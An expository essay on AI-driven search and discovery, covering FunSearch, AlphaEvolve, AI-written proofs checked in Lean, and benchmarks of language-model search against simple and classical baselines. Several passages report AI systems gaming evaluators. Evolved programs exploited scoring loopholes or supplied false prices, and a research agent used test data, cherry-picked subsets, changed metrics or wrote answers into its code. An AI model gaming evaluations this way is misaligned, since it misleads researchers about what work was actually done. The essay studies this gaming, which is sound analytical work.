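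Another weakness of rediscovery as evidence is that people notice what they recognise. In AutoML-Zero's experiments with ten classes of image, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the network's own weights, and none of the 30 control runs did. The team had no explanation. This may be a useful mechanism or a quirk of small images. Only an unfamiliar result like this could turn out to be new, yet it has drawn far less attention than the rediscovery of backpropagation.

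## Algorithms and proofs that a machine can check

Automated search is easier to evaluate in mathematics than in machine learning. A program can count the multiplications in an algorithm or check every step of a proof, and the answer doesn't depend on a proxy task or a random seed. It is also fairly easy to check whether a result improves on published records, though harder to tell whether the idea behind it is new.

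### FunSearch

In December 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs that build mathematical objects. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contain no line. Three different lists form a line if the digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3, as 00, 01 and 02 do. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given $n$. For $n=8$ there are 6,561 lists, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch contained 496 of them.

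People wrote a fixed outline, which in simplified form is:

```
chosen = []
for v in all lists, highest priority(v) first:
    if v forms no line with two lists in chosen:
        add v to chosen
score = size of chosen
```

The language model could change only the function `priority`. The seed program gives every list the same priority, so the outline goes through the lists in numerical order and accepts exactly those made of 0s and 1s. For $n=8$, this gives a cap set of size $2^8=256$.

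FunSearch improves the seed in a loop. It takes two earlier versions of the function from a database and puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the worse one first. The prompt ends with the empty heading of version 2, and the model fills in the function. The evaluator runs the outline with the new function, discards the program if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. The database keeps several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success can't crowd out everything else. Periodically, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts them with the best programs from the others.

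The search found a cap set of size 512, though in only 4 of 140 runs. The team could read the output because it was a short program rather than a list of 512 items. On a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in a successful program, restricted the search to symmetrical solutions and set another record.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued with the psychologist Gary Marcus that FunSearch was probably not a milestone in scientific discovery. In their view, people had done much of the work, and the language model supplied variations on a piece of code. That description is fair, but the cap set was still new, and others could check it without relying on DeepMind.

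### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is a larger version of FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one short Python function and needed around a million samples from a fairly weak model. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

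A user supplies a description of the problem, a working but usually naive program, and an evaluator. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system then samples from earlier programs and a pool of prompts, and gives the samples to the language models, which write modifications. It compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. Besides islands, the database can use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program in each of many categories, such as short programs and long ones. A long program with a mediocre score can stay in the database and lead to a better one.

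*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They understood many details of what they wanted only after seeing what the search produced.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49.

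All these algorithms fit one template. Let $a_i$ be the entries of the first matrix, $b_j$ those of the second and $c_l$ those of the answer. Then

$$p_k=\Big(\sum_i u_{ik}\,a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{jk}\,b_j\Big),\qquad c_l=\sum_{k=1}^{R} w_{lk}\,p_k$$

Each $p_k$ is one multiplication, and $R$ is the number of them. Finding an algorithm means finding coefficients $u$, $v$ and $w$ that give the right answer for every pair of matrices. A computer can check the coefficients exactly by multiplying out the formulas. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for coefficients by gradient descent, and improved it over 15 rounds of changes until the program found a solution with $R=48$.

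Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method can be applied recursively. It treats a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of blocks and each block as a smaller grid, so the saving recurs at every level. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, which have five levels, Strassen's method needs $49^5$, or about 282 million, multiplications, and the new one needs $48^5$, or about 255 million, which is 10% fewer. The number of multiplications grows as $n^{2.792}$ instead of $n^{2.807}$.

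Shmuel Winograd had published a method in the 1960s that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the same number as AlphaEvolve's, and Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. Their methods rely on $xy$ being equal to $yx$, which is true of numbers but not of blocks of a matrix, so they can't be applied level by level to larger matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in 2022, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's algorithm used complex numbers, which are slower to multiply than real numbers, but Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon converted it into a version that uses ordinary fractions.

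People had proved far lower exponents for matrix multiplication than AlphaEvolve's result gives, about 2.371 by 2024, but the algorithms behind them are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice. AlphaEvolve's result is a record for small blocks, and engineers still have to weigh the saved multiplication against extra additions and memory traffic.

### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

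Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on about 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on roughly 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was in the kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Improving on about 20% is a good rate for problems that specialists had worked on, although simpler ways of using language models have since done well on similar problems.

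At Google, AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for dividing up the matrix multiplications in a kernel (a small program that runs on an AI chip) used to train Gemini models. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

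The two percentages are consistent, because the kernel accounts for only part of the training. If it takes up a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the share of total time saved is

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s=1.23$, the bracket is 0.187, so a saving of 1% implies that $f$ is about 5.3%. In a training run of 100 days, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days and now takes 4.3. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save just 5.3 days. A 1% saving is still worth having for a company that spends billions on computing. Since Gemini models wrote the code, this is also a real but small case of AI speeding up its own development.

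### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran a larger trial on 67 problems from several fields. The system matched the best known answer on most and beat it on several. In some cases it generalized solutions for particular sizes into a general formula.

AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on how people set up the problem. It was very good at finding loopholes in an evaluator. If the scoring tolerated small rounding errors, the search would find a degenerate arrangement that scored well because of them, and the mathematicians had to switch to exact arithmetic or stricter scoring. Smooth scores also worked better than pass-or-fail ones. As a hypothetical example, if the goal were to place ten points so that no two are closer than one unit, an evaluator that returns only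 "valid" or "invalid" would score all invalid arrangements the same, whereas one that returns the smallest distance would reward each improvement. Including expert advice in the prompt often improved the results too.

The best outcomes combined several systems and people. A Kakeya set over a finite field contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction, the reasoning system Deep Think proved that it worked in general, and AlphaProof turned a proof into a form that a computer could check. AlphaEvolve's constructions for the related Nikodym problem were complicated. Tao simplified the idea by hand, found a better construction and published it separately.

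### Reasoning models and proof checkers

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve return mathematical objects and programs. Finding a cap set of size 512 proves that one exists, but ruling out one of size 513 requires a written proof, because examples cannot show that none exists. During 2026, language models that reason at length in ordinary text began to write proofs for famous open problems. These models have no fixed search space in the sense used so far, because any argument that can be written in words or symbols is a candidate.

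The evaluator for such work is usually Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims.

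On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. They cover 377 open problems, according to ynet's *ההישג המטורף של OpenAI*, and OpenAI put the average computing time at about three hours per solution. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists the ones closest to computer science. These include major claims, such as a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. OpenAI says in its notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification, that not all have Lean versions, and that some of those without "could have issues".

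Three weeks later OpenAI claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ choices. Researchers had assumed since 1999 that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, and hundreds of papers rely on this assumption. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions in less than exponential time, although a refutation only requires deciding whether one exists. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own refutation hours later and attributed the core algorithm to a Claude model working without human input. Both algorithms are purely theoretical.

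OpenAI asked outside experts to organise the checking for this release. It called the results "raw research data", as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* notes. Two of the people who took on checking the 3-SAT result, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis.

### The papers of 24 November

On 24 November OpenAI published a further batch of results. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes several of them. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who has worked on these questions for decades, had led open online collaborations to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (2010) and the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture (2015–16). OpenAI claims to have resolved both conjectures and to have found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. If correct,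 the algorithm would be the most useful of these results for the theory of algorithms.

A linear program asks for the best value of a weighted sum under linear limits, for instance the most profitable mix of products given fixed supplies of labour and material. The ellipsoid method of 1979 solves any linear program with $d$ unknowns, $n$ limits and $L$ bits of data in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $L$. The dependence on $L$ is awkward because changing a limit from 10 to 10.000001 makes the data longer and the guarantee worse, even though $n$ and $d$ stay the same. A strongly polynomial algorithm needs a number of arithmetic operations bounded by a polynomial in $n$ and $d$ alone. Researchers had looked for one for more than four decades.

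The Hirsch result concerns the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs. A linear program's constraints enclose a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The conjecture was that any two corners are joined by a route whose number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in $n$ and $d$. OpenAI's paper describes polytopes in which even the shortest route between some corners is longer than that. This doesn't conflict with a fast algorithm for linear programming, since an algorithm need not follow the edges.

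Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. She points out that working software relies on tricks the conjecture ignores, such as slightly perturbing the limits. An AI system also told her that the smallest polytope in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions.

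Another paper in the batch concerns matrix multiplication. OpenAI had claimed in October that the exponent could be as low as 9/4, or 2.25, well below the human record of 2.371. The new paper claims that no lower exponent is possible, because any method needs at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{9/4}$$

multiplications or divisions. The argument, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) summarises it, is by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to check several lists for repeated entries with a smaller circuit than earlier work had proved necessary. The bound is about very large matrices. For 4×4 ones it comes to 12, so it leaves open whether anyone can improve on AlphaEvolve's 48. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* stresses that the result makes no existing chip faster.

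### What has been checked, and by whom

By the end of November, machines had checked much more of this work than people had.

| Claim | Check by machine | Check by people |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI completed a Lean check on 17 October; Anthropic also published Lean files | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT took on the review of OpenAI's proof |
| Riemann Hypothesis is true | The organisation that develops Lean checked the code; independent mathematicians ran several checkers | Too long for anyone to read in full |
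| VP ≠ VNP | Both companies published Lean proofs; Anthropic's passed three independent checkers | No full review on record |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | Lean proof of a narrower statement | No independent review announced |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | Lean proof from OpenAI | None reported |
| Strongly polynomial linear programming | Reported as machine-checked | None reported |

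The linear-programming claim rests on OpenAI's paper and a machine check. Faisal (2026) wrote on 30 November, in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, that no human had yet verified the batch of results. Kalai heard about the results from the mathematician Jesús De Loera, who was planning an online seminar to study them. Huiberts believes the Hirsch disproof because it has a Lean certificate, but says she has not looked at the proof.

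Her confidence is reasonable, but a certificate can cover less than the paper does. In the matrix result, the paper allows algorithms to divide, while the Lean version covers only those that do not. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expected the 3-SAT proof to survive, but said that people have to check that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. This is much less work than checking a proof, but it requires an expert.

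The extreme case is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude, and released about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof can be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs at once. The proof is among the most thoroughly checked results in the group, but nobody can yet explain why it works.

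### Proofs without understanding

Many mathematicians regard that as a serious defect. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, introduced a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists, who accept that language models can now solve major open problems but object to how companies are using them. In an October lecture quoted in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tao called further blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics. He later said on a podcast that the companies treat their proofs like "toxic waste", a by-product of training that they release after minimal cleanup. He objects because the models produce answers without understanding and can't explain the proofs, according to Faisal (2026) in *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*. Tao remains positive about AI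 in general and wants people and machines to work together in large teams.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know next. An unexplained proof may contain a powerful new idea, but others can't build on that idea until someone finds and states it.

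Lean does not help trace where a proof's ideas came from. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, in just under an hour with 64 copies of the model running in parallel. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof very nice, short and elementary, and thought people could have found it in the 1980s. He also traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI had not cited, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Bloom suspects that people tried the natural approach, saw it fail and gave up, whereas the model kept trying small variations. He expects more such successes, but only on problems that can be solved with known theory and patience, which are probably a small share.

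Some of the later results, from the autumn, seem to owe less to patience. Amnon Shashua, an Israeli computer scientist, singles out Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP. The claim dates from 1979 and is about formulas such as the determinant, which for a 2×2 matrix is $ad-bc$, and the permanent, which is $ad+bc$. Efficient methods exist for computing large determinants, and the proof implies that none exists for large permanents. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, Shashua says that a human mathematician would never have thought of the tools Claude chose. He runs a company that sells AI for this kind of work, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but the proof is in a readable 70-page article that other experts can judge.

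The published successes also come from an unknown number of attempts, although AlphaEvolve's tally on 50 problems included the failures. When OpenAI announced an earlier set of ten results, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions or the amount of human steering for the Hirsch paper, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the model.

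### Grading the results

AlphaEvolve's kernel rule counts as tuning because it chooses better sizes for the pieces of an existing calculation. The Cycle Double Cover proof recombines earlier work, if Bloom is right about its sources.

The 48-multiplication algorithm is hard to classify, but "new component" fits better than "tuning" because it has no known predecessor that works on blocks, and its advantage grows with the size of the matrix. It could literally be called tuning, since three tables of coefficients describe it completely, but the same is true of Strassen's algorithm, which nobody would call a tuned version of schoolbook multiplication. The idea of saving a multiplication in a small case and applying the method recursively was Strassen's. FunSearch's cap set is also new, though it is a single mathematical object rather than a mechanism.

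The algorithms for 3-SAT and linear programming would be very important new components if they hold up. They might even start new paradigms in the theory of computation, where researchers had used the hardness of 3-SAT as a working assumption. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the recent results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions). A shared framework like this can be part of a paradigm, but so far much of the work built on it comes from the companies' own models, and outside mathematicians have had only days or weeks to take it up.

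None of these results is a new way for machines to learn. Faster matrix multiplication, if it ever became practical, would speed up existing networks without changing how they are trained. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) comes closest to addressing training itself. Modern networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, and the paper reports an AI-assisted answer to a question about how fast the earliest known form of it works. Stefan Kaczmarz published that form in 1937 as a method for solving systems of linear equations. It takes one equation at a time and moves the current guess to the nearest point that satisfies it, so a guess of (0, 0) and the equation $x+y=2$ give (1, 1).

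## Language-model search compared with simpler methods

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve returned results that anyone can check, but a correct result doesn't show which part of the system produced it. Perhaps the language model would have written an equally good program if asked enough times. Comparisons with random search raised a similar doubt about neural architecture search in 2019. In 2026 several groups ran equivalent tests on language-model searches, and in most of these tests the elaborate part of the search added little.

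### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve from the Japanese company Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve keeps several populations of programs and has tens of adjustable settings. The simpler baseline, independent sampling, sends Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. The other, conditioned sampling, works in rounds of 20 programs. After the first round, each prompt also includes three programs from the previous round and their scores. The baseline picks these three at random from the programs that ran without crashing, regardless of score.

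The team gave each method $20 of model use for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack 26 circles in a square (largest sum of radii) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
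| Heilbronn problem: place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing problem in 11 dimensions (most spheres) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lowest bound) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on the kissing problem, but this win means little because all three methods failed to improve on an already known arrangement of 592 spheres. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

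The comparison also uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Small differences could therefore be luck. But Gideoni and colleagues adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it was not competitive under its default settings. They also had little reason to make it look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there.

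The baselines also performed well on other kinds of task. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve in eight of ten programming contests on hard optimization problems, with 50 programs per method. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions.

All of the methods did worse than a simple majority vote over repeated answers when they designed a sequence of model calls for answering mathematics questions. Their designs scored more than ten points lower on new questions than on the questions used in the search, while the majority vote dropped by only about five. The search questions were few and the scores noisy, so the methods had mostly picked designs that scored well by chance.

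### A human change to the search space

The uncertainty inequality shows what the search could and couldn't contribute. It concerns an even function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes the same function as a mix of waves. Neither may be positive at zero. If $A(f)$ is the smallest radius beyond which $f$ is never negative, then

$$A(f)\,A(\hat f)\ge C$$

for some constant $C$, and the problem is to find the largest $C$ for which this always holds. Any particular function gives an upper bound on $C$, so a lower number is better. Mathematicians had tried functions of the form

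$$f(x)=e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{N}\alpha_n H_{4n}\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\big)$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, and the $\alpha_n$ are adjustable. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so the bound is just $A(f)^2$. With $N=3$, people had reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved this to 0.3521, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.5934.

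Gideoni's team then raised $N$ to 7 and rescaled the polynomials, because the leading coefficient of the highest-degree polynomial is usually $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, and numbers that large cause rounding problems. With this version, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The human change improved the bound by 0.0039, roughly 20 times as much as the search had.

The evaluator accepted only the four-term form, so no search could add terms to the sum, even though the idea is simple and a language model could well have suggested it. The reverse experiment was consistent with this result. When the team limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same, lower total of 2.514.

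Prompts can also bring human expertise into a search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result, recommends circles of different sizes and names suitable optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. These are very few runs, but a paper that gives such hints only to its own system could easily credit the search method for a gain that came from the prompt. The hints seem to suit ShinkaEvolve in particular, since both baselines did slightly worse with them.

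### Counting tokens instead of programs

Gideoni's team gave each method the same amount of money. Researchers more often give each method the same number of programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours evolution. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and some earlier ones, and it grows during the run, whereas a fresh request contains only the task.

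The team analysed 600 logged runs of GPT-5 mini, covering three evolutionary systems and five tasks. One evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7, so the tokens for 1,000 evolved programs would be enough to generate about 5,700 independent ones.

With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. In Gideoni's results, conditioned sampling also did better than independent sampling on that problem, by 9%. Small edits can keep improving a good arrangement of points, so building on earlier attempts helps.

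Evolution gained little on these tasks whether its advantage was counted by programs or by tokens, so the change of unit matters less than the paper's title suggests. After Oved and colleagues removed programs that cheated, evolution's advantage was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations when counted by programs. Switching to tokens lowered the average advantage only from 8.5% to 6.9%.

Evolution's advantage was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging 30% at equal tokens across three of the tasks and exceeding 50% on one. By the end of the GPT-5 mini comparison, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still getting better, so longer runs would probably widen the gap.

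Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, give a possible reason the model matters. They ran 15 older models through the same evolutionary loop, twice on each of eight tasks. Models that were almost equally good at solving a task in one attempt sometimes reached very different final scores. Runs that made frequent small improvements reached the best final scores, and the novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score.

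### Programs that exploit the evaluator

The largest apparent win for evolution in the token study came from a program that scheduled only three of its 300 transactions. The task was to schedule all of them for the highest throughput, but the evaluator accepted the result, which made evolution look 5.06 times as good as independent sampling. When the team re-ran the programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

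Evolutionary search spreads such loopholes because it builds on the highest-scoring programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same loophole. The final top-ranked program exploited a loophole in only 3 of 120 runs on this task, but a researcher who reports the best of many runs will pick such a run.

Another loophole was harder to find. In a task about sending data cheaply across a network, some programs supplied false prices for the connections, and the evaluator used them to calculate the bill. Rerunning these programs produced the same false score, so the team caught them only by comparing the submitted prices with those of the real network.

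Agents that edit whole research projects have more ways to cheat. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave an agent the published code and data for 12 scientific prediction tasks and found serious gaming in five. The agent had used test data to choose models, reported results on a favourable subset, changed the metric or written the answers into the code. After the researchers moved the test data and scoring out of the agents' reach, neither automated auditors nor human spot checks found any gaming in the main experiments. A good evaluator can therefore prevent much of this gaming, but people first had to repair each benchmark by hand.

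### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a small experiment called autoresearch. A coding agent receives a 630-line program that trains a language model of about 50 million parameters. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and measures its bits per byte on held-out text. If the score falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

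According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies had used for years. His figures couldn't settle the dispute because he had not run an older method on the same task.

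### Classical methods on the same task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, made the missing comparison between language models and classical search methods. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's program, such as the network's depth, the batch size and several learning rates, and chose a range for each. Classical methods could change only these 14 values, while a code-editing agent could rewrite the whole training program. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent running the language models. The team ran every search with three random seeds.

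The strongest classical method was TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which dates from 2011. It splits past trials into a good group and the rest, then tries values that are common in the good group and rare in the other. Another classical method, CMA-ES, draws new settings from a normal distribution centered on its current best guess, and shifts and reshapes that distribution as results come in.

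The team's hybrid, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. In about 30% of trials, the model receives the centre, size and shape of the cloud, along with recent results, and may replace the settings CMA-ES proposes. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61, and the language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. The model also chose a more memory-efficient attention pattern. The trial set a new best score for that run.

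| Method | Bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

All the methods started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991. To judge a gap between two methods with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, we can divide it by its standard error:

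$$\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/3}}$$

The 3 is the number of seeds. With so few runs, this ratio should be about 3 or more before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search and TPE | 0.0105 | 6.4 |
| Random search and code-editing agent | 0.0103 | 5.2 |
| TPE and Centaur | 0.0029 | 2.2 |
| Code-editing agent and Centaur | 0.0031 | 1.8 |
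| Code-editing agent and TPE | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

TPE and the code-editing agent both clearly beat random search, but neither clearly beats the other. Centaur's lead suggests that it is better, but could still be luck. It is also unclear how much Centaur's performance depends on a strong language model. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model choosing the settings in 10% of trials, it scored 0.9744, though with just two seeds. The score worsened to 0.9902 when a 27-billion-parameter model controlled 80% of trials.

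The agent in this test saw the current program and the earlier results, but it could not search the internet or look up papers, an important limitation compared with Karpathy's agent. Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding such tools in future work.

### Tests with newer models

Several stronger models have appeared since Opus 4.6, but nobody seems to have published an exact re-run with them. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes three-seed runs of autoresearch with newer models. However, it compares a system that coordinates several models with single models, so it can't show whether any of the newer models would beat TPE.

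On pure hyperparameter tuning, a newer model still had no clear advantage over random search. In *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which covers 30 tuning tasks, random search gets a normalised score of 0.325. GPT-5.5 scored 0.022 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.116 to 0.156, so it could be better or worse than random search. TPE did no better than random search on these tasks, so its strong result on Karpathy's program may not carry over to other tasks.

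*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on a modified version of Karpathy's task. Each search had to reduce one of nine quantities, such as model size or training time, while keeping the model's quality above a fixed threshold, whereas the original goal was to lower the loss. Each search could run up to 100 experiments.

TPE came last in the Opus 5 comparison. It shrank the model from 50 million parameters to 26 million, while the language-model systems shrank it to between 13 and 18 million. Sequential Search, the simplest of those systems, ranked second with both language models. It keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts the change if it helps, much as Karpathy's loop does.

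No elaborate system was as consistent. AutoScientists, which coordinates several agents, ranked first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. With Astra, however, it used on average only about 30 of its 100 experiments. Training used the same random seed for every candidate, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

### What a fixed list of settings leaves out

TPE's poor result supports Karpathy's reply to his critics. He called the old neural architecture search "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. A method that adjusts 14 numbers can't add a fifteenth, and it can't replace one type of layer with another unless someone has listed that option in advance.

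Zhong and colleagues measured how much an agent benefits from being free to change any code. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 eight GPUs and 12 hours to improve published scientific models, either with that freedom or limited to running random search and TPE over the existing hyperparameters.

| Benchmark | Improvement, any code (mean of four runs) | Improvement, hyperparameters only |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity networks (PFDelta) | 47.9% | 4.6% |
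| Images of Mars (Mars-Bench) | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Chemical mixtures (CheMixHub) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Dark-matter signals (TIDMAD) | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| DNA activity (DART-Eval) | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Changing stars and other objects (ATAT) | 0.5% | 0.2% |

On every benchmark except ATAT, where neither version gained much, the gap is larger in percentage terms than any in Ferreira's comparison. Code editing probably had less chance to stand out in Karpathy's program, because he had already built it from good components and exposed its most important settings. Even there, Ferreira's team found that an agent using the 27-billion-parameter model did better when it could edit the code, reaching 0.9814, than when it had to choose the 14 values, reaching only 0.9904.

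Better code-editing systems may achieve much larger gains. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports that a plain version of Karpathy's loop stopped improving at about 0.977 after some 255 runs, while the paper's own system kept improving to 0.934. The system's developers ran this single example themselves, on different hardware from Ferreira's, but the gap is more than ten times Centaur's lead over TPE.

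Researchers already know many of the changes that a fixed list excludes. The gain on the Mars images came mainly from replacing one published object detector with another, Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015. On the electricity task, the best runs added a squared version of the evaluation metric to the training loss, a less obvious change that the agent found in only two of four runs. In the Arena experiments, agents shrank the language model by storing one block of layers and applying it eight times, with separately learned strengths at each depth. TPE could not have made that change by adjusting the existing settings, but researchers had already published looped transformers of this kind.

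## How novel the architectures designed by language models are

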